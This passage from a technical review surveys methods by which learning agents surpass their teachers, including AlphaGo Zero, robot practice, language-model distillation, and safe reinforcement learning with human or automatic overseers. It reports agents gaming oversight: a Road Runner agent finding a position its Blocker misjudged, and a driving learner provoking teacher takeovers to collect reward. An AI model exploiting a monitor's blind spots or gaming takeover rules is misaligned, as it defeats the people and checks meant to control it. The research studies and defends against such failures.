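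Judging an action by how well the teacher would do afterwards can also make the action look too good. Ross and Bagnell describe a teacher who takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, while a longer and safer road leads to the same place. The narrow road has a high value because the teacher drives it well. A learner that can't steer precisely enough will still choose that road and eventually fall off, although it could have managed the longer one.

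### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go gave researchers an unusually clean test because its rules define winning exactly and a program can play itself any number of times. To build DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions kept out of training, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. They then copied the network and improved the copy with the policy gradient rule above, in games against earlier versions of itself.

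The improved network beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network that only imitated human moves had won 11% against Pachi. The full AlphaGo added a second network that estimated who would win, and a tree search that explored promising continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, according to a University of Alberta course page.

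The network trained to imitate human games still worked better inside the search than the stronger network that reinforcement learning produced from it. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, DeepMind, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. In each position, its network proposed moves and estimated who would win, and a tree search used these estimates to choose a better move. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero was in effect its own teacher, because the search improved on the network's choices at each round. The final network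 was rated 3,055 Elo points by itself and 5,185 with the search. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals in online games.

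The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two changes to that design were worth around 600 Elo points each. Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and design, but with human games and hand-chosen inputs. Master started from human games and was already far above the best human players, so copying people at the start does not impose a ceiling if a reward takes over afterwards. This qualifies DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master suggests that starting from human games held Master back somewhat, although the match compared only one trained version of each program.

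In a side experiment, a network of the same design trained only on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at playing. It predicted their moves 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. Yet the self-taught program was already beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

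### Robots that practise after the lesson

A robot arm can't practise by playing 29 million games, and it has no game rules to determine whether it has assembled a shelf correctly. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), addresses both problems. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times by steering the robot with a hand controller. A classifier trained on examples collected in advance recognises success from camera images. During practice, the robot gets a reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise. The person watches and takes over to correct mistakes. Each training batch draws half its data from the demonstrations and half from practice.

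The robot also learns a $Q$ function for its *own* current policy. This is the full reinforcement learning of the A and B example, so the robot can go beyond what the person would do next. The system discounts later rewards, so finishing sooner is worth more, and training pushes the robot to become faster than its demonstrations.

The tasks included whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, flipping an object in a pan, and assembling a computer motherboard, an IKEA shelf and a timing belt. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours on the real robot, and the final policies succeeded almost every time. Compared with imitation from the same amount of human data, success rates were about twice as high on average and execution was 1.8 times faster. Someone has to stay close by to correct the robot, so the training time also roughly measures the human time each task needs, apart from the demonstrations and classifier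 examples.

Luo and colleagues describe the robot's speed on almost all tasks as superhuman. Steering a robot with a hand controller is slower than using one's own hands, so a robot can surpass this kind of teacher and still be slower than a person doing the job directly.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, apply a related method, RECAP, to a much larger model at the company Physical Intelligence. Their robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. RECAP then improves the model in rounds:

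1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure and may step in to correct it.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. A mistake shows up as a sudden rise in that number.
3. The developers compare what happened after each action with what the second network predicted, and mark the action as better or worse than expected.
4. The robot's model trains on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, the input is set to "better".

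The last step lets the model learn from failures without copying them. In theory, asking for "better" actions gives a policy that improves on whichever mixture of people and robot produced the data. RECAP is closer to AggreVaTe than to HIL-SERL because it values actions by how that mixture would have continued. Amin and colleagues accept this limitation because the estimate is simple and reliable, and they can repeat the step as new data comes in.

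On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Practice improved on copying alone, but these results do not compare the robot with the people who taught it.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) also combines demonstration, correction and reward. It starts from 20 successful demonstrations for each of five tasks on a real robot arm, and tests the final policies without human intervention, which is necessary for comparing them with the teacher.

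### Language models that copy a stronger model

Developers often build a small language model by training it to copy a larger one, which is called distillation. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes an answer, and the large model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) at that point. Training then moves the small model's probabilities towards the large model's. This is DAgger applied to text, because the teacher labels situations that the learner reached through its own actions.

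*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts to language models two older algorithms that learn from both a teacher and a reward, AggreVaTe and LOLS. Its D²LOLS algorithm makes one-step improvements on a teacher model for a set number of rounds and then switches to reinforcement learning.

Without a reward, the learner usually ends up below its teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation raises the learner's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but not above the teacher's, and smaller learners stay further below the teacher. No distilled model solved as large a share of problems in a single attempt as it could solve at least once in many attempts before distillation. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems that the learner could already sometimes solve.

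A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small model learned better from a teacher whose reasoning resembled its own than from one that scored higher on benchmarks.

Part of the problem is that the teacher's signal mixes reasoning with style. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much teacher and learner differed on each token in answers to mathematics problems. The average difference was 3.5 times as large for wording and formatting as for mathematical content. The paper's alternative method bases the size of each update on how the learner has changed since its basic pretraining, and uses the teacher only as a filter on the direction. With a teacher that averaged 73.8% on six mathematics tests, a learner with 1.7 billion parameters rose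 from 25.0% to 43.2% under ordinary distillation and to 53.1% under the new method. A learner with 8 billion parameters scored higher than the same teacher. This stage used no reward, so the extra ability presumably came from the learner's earlier training.

Agents can surpass their teacher during distillation and then lose some of the gain. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. A small Gemma model's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7%. Its teacher, a much larger Gemma model, scored 68.9%.

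This happens because copying quickly repairs the learner's weak decisions but more slowly weakens good decisions that the teacher wouldn't have made. Suppose a task needs two right decisions. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, of attempts. The learner gets the first right 99% of the time and the second only 10%, so it succeeds in about 10%. If training raises the second to 83% while the first is still near 99%, success rises to about 82%. Further copying lowers the first to 83% too, and success falls to the teacher's 69%. The training pressure on a token is the learner's probability minus the teacher's, so the learner loses confidence wherever it is more confident than the teacher, even if the choice led to success.

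Zhong and colleagues use a reward to stop this. When an episode succeeds, their method, SPOD, ignores the teacher on any action that the teacher rates as less likely than the learner does. SPOD also pushes that action's probability back up if it falls below one half. The learner keeps copying the teacher on all other actions. The table gives success rates in per cent for two pairs of models on three sets of tasks.

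| Model pair and task | Teacher | Copying, at its peak | Copying, at the end | SPOD, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, household tasks | 80.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, online shopping | 34.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, science experiments | 42.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, household tasks | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma, online shopping | 38.0 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemma, science experiments | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |

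SPOD beat the teacher in all six settings, though by less than a point in the last. It also beat reinforcement learning on the same success signal by 5.5 points on average across the three Qwen tasks, so the teacher's advice still helped. The results come from small learners and three training runs per setting, and larger models may behave differently.

### Where the reward has to be right

In all of these cases, the learner had a signal that was right in places where the teacher was wrong. In the road example, the signal is the 12 points at B. In Go, it is the final result of the game, which shows that a move was good even if no professional would have played it. On household tasks that the teachers usually failed, the teachers succeeded 16.0% and 4.7% of the time, while the learners trained with SPOD succeeded 71.0% and 75.2% of the time. The success signal was as accurate on those tasks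 as on tasks the teachers could do.

The same condition helps explain why a teacher's ability is a poor guide to its usefulness. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several teachers for the same learner, and the one with the highest scores was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token-by-token signal separated the learner's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

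The reward signal can also come from a teacher who, like a sports coach, is better at judging results than at performing the task. But when the teacher misjudges results, the reward contains those mistakes, and a learner using trial and error tends to find and exploit the ones that favour it.

Even an accurate reward can miss parts of an agent's behavior. SPOD's signal marks whole episodes as successes, so it also protects useless or careless actions within them. HIL-SERL's reward is one for a finished task and zero otherwise, with no penalty for rough handling. For tasks in which the robot presses against objects, Luo and colleagues rely on a separate low-level controller to keep the arm's movements safe, both while the robot explores and after it has surpassed its teacher.

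## Training with a teacher who can take over

Trial and error includes errors, and a learner that only finds out from a penalty that crashing is bad has to crash first. Shared control reduces that cost by keeping the teacher at the controls during training. At every step the teacher and the learner each propose an action, and a rule determines which one goes to the car, robot or game. The policy in charge is then a mixture of the two:

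$$\pi_b = \begin{cases}\pi_t & \text{where the rule puts the teacher in charge}\\ \pi_l & \text{everywhere else}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the teacher's policy, $\pi_l$ the learner's, and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, which collects the training data. The mixture's return measures performance during training, but the learner's return can be much lower without the teacher.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

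The simplest rule lets the learner do anything except cause a disaster. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games. They call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent would find it unacceptable even from a beginner. A car that drives slowly while it learns is tolerable, for example, and one that hits a pedestrian is not. Their scheme has three stages:

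1. For 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the game instead and gives the agent a penalty.
2. The researchers train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to err on the side of blocking, since a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.
3. The Blocker replaces the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed, and stays on for good.

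Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand of them in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the person and then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None, and the agent mastered the game |
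| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None, and the agent played well |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

The Pong agent kept attempting catastrophes at a rate of about $10^{-2}$ per episode long after it had mastered the game, even though every attempt was penalized. Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent stops entering the forbidden zone, its training data no longer include examples of the penalty for entering. The probability the agent gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and when they also made the agent always take its most probable action, attempts stopped.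 Always taking the most probable action did not help while learning was still on.

In a comparison run, the agent received the penalties but nothing blocked it after the first stage. Its catastrophe rate fell substantially but did not appear to reach zero in any of the games. Removing the Blocker from the trained Pong agent would presumably have had a similar effect.

An agent that profits from a forbidden outcome is in effect searching for situations that its automatic guard misjudges, as happened in the game Road Runner. Dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets an agent replay part of that level, which earns more points than struggling with Level 2. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another: it ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing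 like that position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The human time this scheme needs is the time per observation, times the number of observations per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see. In Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations, which raises the human time to about 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with dangerous ledges in many distant rooms, the estimate is at least a year.

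### Taking over when the learner acts differently

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Overseeing a driving agent often takes more skill, because someone has to steer the car away if it is already heading for a barrier. In Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the method of Peng and colleagues, the teacher therefore takes over the driving, and the learner also trains on the teacher's actions.

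In EGPO, the teacher is a neural network, trained beforehand, that gives a probability to every possible action. If it gives the learner's proposed action a probability below a threshold, the teacher acts instead. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected number of failures during training, discounted over time, is at most a multiple of the teacher's chance of taking an unsafe action at each step. A safer teacher or a stricter threshold lowers this limit.

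The researchers trained learners in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads and traffic, then tested them without the teacher on scenes not used in training. The learner reached its destination about as often as the teacher, in 85% of test drives against 86%, and had fewer collisions, 0.56 per drive against 1.26. When the researchers used teachers with success rates of 60% and 30%, training became more dangerous and the learners received less reward.

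Without a limit on takeovers, the learner learned to exploit the teacher by driving straight at the edge of the road, which made the teacher take over and earn the reward. When the learner drove alone, it never reached its destination. EGPO prevents this by limiting takeovers per episode and raising a penalty whenever the learner exceeds the limit.

The same method worked with a person as the teacher. After 15,000 steps of supervised practice, the learner reached its destination in 90% of its drives, while a standard safe reinforcement learning method needed 185,000 steps for a similar result. There were about 6 collisions during training when a person supervised and 452 without one. The trial used a single map, so it did not test transfer.

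*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) explains why a teacher can hold a learner back if it takes over whenever the learner's action differs too much from its own. Suppose the learner tries to overtake a slow car, but its cautious teacher would stay behind. The teacher takes over every time the learner pulls out, so the learner never completes an overtaking manoeuvre during training and can't learn from the reward that overtaking is better.

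Their Theorem 3.3 covers a close relative of EGPO's rule, in which the teacher takes over when the learner gives the teacher's own actions an average log-probability below $\varepsilon$:

$$J(\pi_t) + M \;\ge\; J(\pi_b) \;\ge\; J(\pi_t) - M, \qquad M = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H-\varepsilon}$$

$J$ is the expected return, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $H$ is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, which measures how much its actions vary. $\beta$ is the share of steps on which the teacher acts, weighted by how much the two policies differ. The theorem in the main text has $J(\pi_t)$ in the middle where it should have the behaviour policy's return, and the appendix has the correct version. The sign of $H$ also looks wrong, since the quantity under the root in the proof works out as $-H-\varepsilon$. Neither issue changes the main point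 that the mixture's return can differ from the teacher's by only a limited amount in either direction.

But that distance can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.2$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100, while $M$ is about 11,300 times the square root. The upper limit therefore rules out nothing unless teacher and learner behave almost identically. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence that this rule holds learners back.

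### Taking over when the learner's move is worse

The alternative from Xue and colleagues, called TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), compares outcomes. The teacher takes over only if

$$V^{\pi_t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_l(\cdot|s)}\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) > \varepsilon$$

The left side is how much return the learner's move would lose if the teacher drove afterwards. AggreVaTe uses the same values to choose actions, while here they determine who acts. The learner may overtake if the return from overtaking is at most $\varepsilon$ less than the return from following.

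Theorem 3.4 then guarantees that

$$J(\pi_b) \ge J(\pi_t) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof adds up the loss at each step, measured by the teacher's values. The loss is zero when the teacher acts and at most $\varepsilon$ when the learner acts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting makes an endless drive count like 100 steps. If the teacher acts on a fraction $\beta = 0.2$ of them, the learner acts on about 80, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it loses at most 0.1 each time. The mixture's return can therefore be at most $0.8 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 8$ below the teacher's. The theorem doesn't limit how far the mixture can exceed the teacher, because this rule never blocks an action merely for being unusual.

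A similar bound covers safety. Let $C$ be the expected total cost of accidents during training, and let $\eta$ be the number of reward points that one unit of cost takes away when the teacher computes its values. Then

$$C(\pi_b) \le C(\pi_t) + \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta(1-\gamma)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\big[J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_t)\big]$$

The last term allows the mixture to have more accidents than the teacher if it also earns more reward. If it earns 5 points more, then with the numbers above it can incur up to 8 + 5 = 13 extra units of cost when $\eta = 1$, and up to 1.3 when $\eta = 10$. In choosing $\eta$, the developer has to decide how much progress an accident is worth.

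Both guarantees apply to the mixture. A separate result limits the gap between the mixture and the learner alone, but that gap can grow with $\beta$. When the teacher acts more often, training is therefore safer, but the guarantees are a weaker guide to how the learner will perform alone. To keep takeovers rare, TS2C penalizes the learner on the step before each one.

Because the teacher's exact values are unknown in practice, TS2C first lets the teacher drive for 50,000 steps, with some noise in its actions, and trains ten networks to estimate them. During training the teacher also takes over when the ten estimates disagree strongly, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. The driving experiments used $\varepsilon = 1.2$. Ignoring the factor $(1-\beta)$, as the appendix version of the theorem does, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 120. That is six times the reward for reaching the destination,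 so how well the method protects a learner has to be judged mostly from the experiments.

These experiments also ran in MetaDrive, with 100 scenes for training and 50 held-out scenes for testing. As teachers, Xue and colleagues used three versions of one agent, saved at different points in its training, with high, medium and low performance. They trained every method with four random seeds. Within 200,000 steps, TS2C learners reached about the same test return with all three teachers, so they surpassed the weaker ones. Under EGPO, the medium and low teachers clearly held the learners back. TS2C also had the lower training cost, and its takeovers became rare soon after the learner began to drive, while EGPO's stayed frequent. In a recorded scene, the TS2C learner overtook a slower car, while the learner under the action-based rule stayed behind it.

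The results were similar with teachers trained by three different algorithms. One of these teachers varied its actions very little, so it gave a low probability to almost any action the learner proposed, and EGPO did very badly with it. TS2C needs only the teacher's value estimates and was unaffected.

On three control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, TS2C beat SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains without a teacher. EGPO did best on the simplest task, balancing a pendulum, where the action is a single number and the best action is never far from the teacher's. It struggled with the hopping and walking robots. The teachers in all these experiments were programs. The held-out scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so they are a milder test of transfer than other tests on unseen scenes.

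The method's most obvious limit is that it needs a reward, since without one there are no values to compare. It also scores a move by what the teacher would do next. In the road example from the previous section, a teacher who would earn only 3 at B makes overtaking score 2 points below the slow road. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the teacher takes over and the learner never sees the exit worth 12. A tolerance above 2 would let the learner overtake, but it would also allow every bad move that loses up to 2 points.

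The rule can also be too lenient. It will let the learner take the narrow road between the cliffs, because the teacher drives it skilfully and so gives it a high value. TS2C also estimates the learner's own values as if the mixture of teacher and learner will act afterwards, so only the penalty for takeovers pushes the learner to prefer a road it can manage alone.

### Withdrawing the teacher

A learner that relies on rescue eventually has to do without it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The parent fits training wheels, later runs behind ready to catch the child, and finally lets go. Just as the parent doesn't need to know how to ride, the teacher in their method, CISR, doesn't need a policy for the task. The teacher has a set of rescues, each of which moves the learner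 to a safe state when it enters certain trigger states, and chooses which rescue to use at each stage of training.

Training is safe if every unsafe state is a trigger state and no single action can lead from a state outside the trigger set into an unsafe one. For example, if a walker on a grid of ice with holes may slip one square in any direction, a rescue that operates on every square next to a hole is enough. If the walker could slide two squares, the rescue would also have to cover squares two steps from a hole.

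A second condition concerns what happens once the teacher has gone. Suppose the task tolerates at most $\kappa$ failures per episode on average. During training, the learner may use at most $\tau_i$ rescues and have at most $\kappa_i$ failures per episode under rescue $i$. If

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

then any policy that meets the training limits is also safe enough alone. In the worst case, every rescue would have been a failure without the teacher, and the limit already counts it as one. For example, if a task tolerates failure in 10% of attempts and the rescues always work, a learner that needs rescuing in no more than 10% of attempts can go without them.

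The type of rescue affects how much the learner learns. On the grid of ice, a soft rescue moved the learner back one step, and a hard rescue sent it back to the start with no allowance for mistakes. Learners given only the soft rescue stopped improving early, because they could recover from errors that would be permanent in the real task. Learners given only the hard rescue explored too little to reach the goal. CISR tries a sequence of rescues on a new learner, then uses the final result to adjust the sequence for the next learner. After 30 learners, it had settled on starting with a soft rescue and switching to the hard one, which worked better than using any one rescue alone or training without rescues.

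The next table shows results from *Lunar Lander*, in which an agent must land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it cannot sense. A rescue starts when the craft leaves a funnel-shaped region above the pad, which is either narrow or wide. Each figure is the average of ten learners trained the same way.

| Training | Successful landings alone | Failures alone | Failures during training |
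|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide (CISR) | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| No rescues | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

CISR reduced failures during training from about 1,229 to fewer than 2, with nearly the same number of successful landings afterwards. The finished agent was no safer, and still failed in one landing out of ten. The schedule carried over to learners with noisy sensors, which failed about 3 times in training, compared with 1,652 times without rescues, and landed about as often. A developer could therefore work out when to withdraw the teacher on cheap or simulated learners and reuse the schedule on others.

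### People who take over late, early or badly

Both takeover rules assume a teacher who can compare actions or values at every step, but people supervise differently. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight volunteers oversaw a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers used a strong policy trained for each task to estimate the value of every situation. When people took over, the robot's latest action was hardly worse than at other moments, but the value had stalled or fallen over the preceding steps. The corrections were often poor, worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of people. They also frequently followed a different plan from the one the robot ended up with, such as grasping an object from the other side.

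Even one person is inconsistent about when to take over. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, each five times, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the second operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds.

One remedy is to take the decision about timing away from the person. Xue, An and Yan (2025), in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, train a second agent, the gate, that determines when the person should have control. In their method, AGSA, each takeover goes as follows:

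1. The gate hands control to the person for a fixed number of steps, usually four.
2. The person says whether the takeover was needed.
3. The person also says whether this takeover went better than the last one. A reward model learns from these comparisons, much as T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations.
4. The learner receives a reward of −1 for the step that led to the takeover and 0 for its other steps. It does not train on the person's actions at all.

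The method assumes that people are better at judging driving than at driving. If the reward model errs by at most $\epsilon_r$ on any step, the mixture's return is at most $2\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)^2$ below the better of the person and the learner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 per step allows a loss of 20, so the bound guarantees little unless the reward model is very accurate.

In simulated walking and running tasks, Xue, An and Yan used programs of low, medium and high skill as teachers in place of people. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, AGSA averaged 94 for the hopping robot, 118 for the walking one and 87 for the running one. Learners that imitated the same teachers with DAgger averaged 43, 30 and 34. RLIF, an earlier method that also learns from the fact that the teacher took over instead of copying the correction, did nearly as well as AGSA on the hopping robot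 but scored only 16 on the running one. The "human" judgments came from a value function based on the true reward, so they were more reliable than a person's would be.

The researchers also asked students who had never used MetaDrive to supervise a car, and added random delays to make the job harder. On held-out roads, the AGSA learner arrived in 40% of its drives, against 19% for the next best method, RLIF. With AGSA, the students had to attend to 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, rather than all of them as with RLIF, and they reported much less strain. An arrival rate of 40% is still low, and the AGSA learner had 5.8 safety violations per drive against RLIF's 3.9, though a car that gets further has more chances to hit something. AGSA's gate resembles methods in which the learner asks for help, but the gate is a separate agent that learns from the person's judgments.

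The 2026 methods mostly let people decide when to take over, and change how the learner uses a takeover. Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore and gives the learner a bonus for the person's corrective actions. A simple bonus would bring back the problem that EGPO had to solve, because value estimates spread backwards in time and the learner would come to value the mistakes that lead to a takeover. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value functions. One includes the bonus and steers the policy. The other contains only the task's reward and supplies all estimates of future value, so the bonus stays attached to the corrections. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus fades and the learner can depart from the person's way of doing the task. In simulation and on real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

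Like TS2C and AGSA, GAINS penalises the step before a takeover. It also allows for the penalty arriving at inconsistent moments by estimating the range of returns that might follow each action, rather than one expected return. The learner then samples several actions and picks the one with the best returns at the low end of its range, which steers it away from actions that sometimes provoke a takeover. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time after 35 to 60 minutes of training. It also finished faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks by remote control.

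Other researchers are changing how much weight takeovers carry, or who performs them. *ROVE* (2026) treats people's takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because such robots are hard to steer. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a falling value estimate triggers an automatic override that steers the robot towards a situation that proved promising in earlier runs. *UniIntervene++* (2026) extends this to an agent that learns, alongside the robot's policy, when to take over, what correction to make and when to hand control back. Both keep a person in reserve for cases the automatic teacher can't handle. That is probably wise, because the Blocker in Road Runner worked only until the agent found a corner of the screen that the Blocker's training data did not cover.

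## Asking the teacher for help when mistakes are permanent

A takeover only helps if the teacher is watching and sees the danger in time. Otherwise the learner has to recognize that it can't handle the situation and ask for help before it acts. This matters most when a mistake is irreversible. A Go program can try a bad opening and lose only one game, but a bad incision by a surgical robot may kill the patient.

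### Why trial and error fails

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

Suppose one action permanently leads to a reward of 1 per step, the other to 0, and the agent acts for a million steps. Whatever rule the agent uses to choose, it loses about half a million points on average across this world and one in which the two actions are swapped. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the agent can find out on its own which action is better only by trying one, and that choice is permanent.

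Researchers measure such losses as regret, the return a learner misses compared with a reference policy. An algorithm learns successfully in this sense if its regret is sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Most proofs of sublinear regret rule out Hell by assumption. Some assume that the agent returns to the start at regular intervals, and others that it can always get from any state to any other. A less obvious way is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent in Hell then counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that algorithms with sublinear regret by this measure over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep experimenting.

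### The destruction theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a stronger version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that eventually act optimally in every computable environment, which means every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an agent, with policy $\pi$, satisfies

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})\Big] = 0$$

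with probability 1 in every such environment $\nu$. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has experienced before step $t$, and $V^*$ is the best value anyone could achieve from there. Values run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap passes. Even this lenient standard turns out to be fatal.

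Their theorem shows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't destroy itself has lost most of its power to act. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-harm.

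The first of the proof's two parts shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it presses an unmarked button ten times, nothing good happens, and it never presses the button again. There is a computable world that matches its experience so far, but in which the eleventh press brings maximum reward forever. In that world the agent would never become optimal, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument applies after any finite number of presses.

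The second part is arithmetic. If destruction stays accessible, some course of action causes it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time the agent tries it. The agent therefore survives $n$ tries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. Because the agent never stops trying, its probability of survival approaches zero.

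The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. An agent may sometimes get maximum reward, but not almost all the time forever. Without this assumption, an agent that had already found near-perfect reward would lose nothing if it stopped exploring.

This should worry a developer less if the agent doesn't have to be optimal in *every* computable world. If the developer can rule out beforehand that the button leads to paradise, the agent has no reason to keep pressing it. The theorem also includes no time limit for the destruction, which could be very distant.

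The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that maximises its expected reward given its beliefs, because such an agent will sometimes decide that an experiment isn't worth trying. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second action gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 after that. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance of that action ever rewarding it at about 1 in 103, and it never tries again. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour. However, the agent may miss something good forever, and whether its caution is sensible depends on the beliefs it started with.

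### Mentee: exploring only through the teacher

The agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, Mentee, never explores by itself. It works as follows:

1. Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for every policy on a list of those the teacher might be following. The list must include the teacher's real policy. Both sets of probabilities must have finite entropy, which means that there is only a finite amount of information to gain.
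2. At each step, Mentee calculates how much it would expect its beliefs to change if the teacher acted for the next $m$ steps, for every length $m$. This is the expected information gain.
3. It hands control to the teacher with a probability that rises with the expected information gain.
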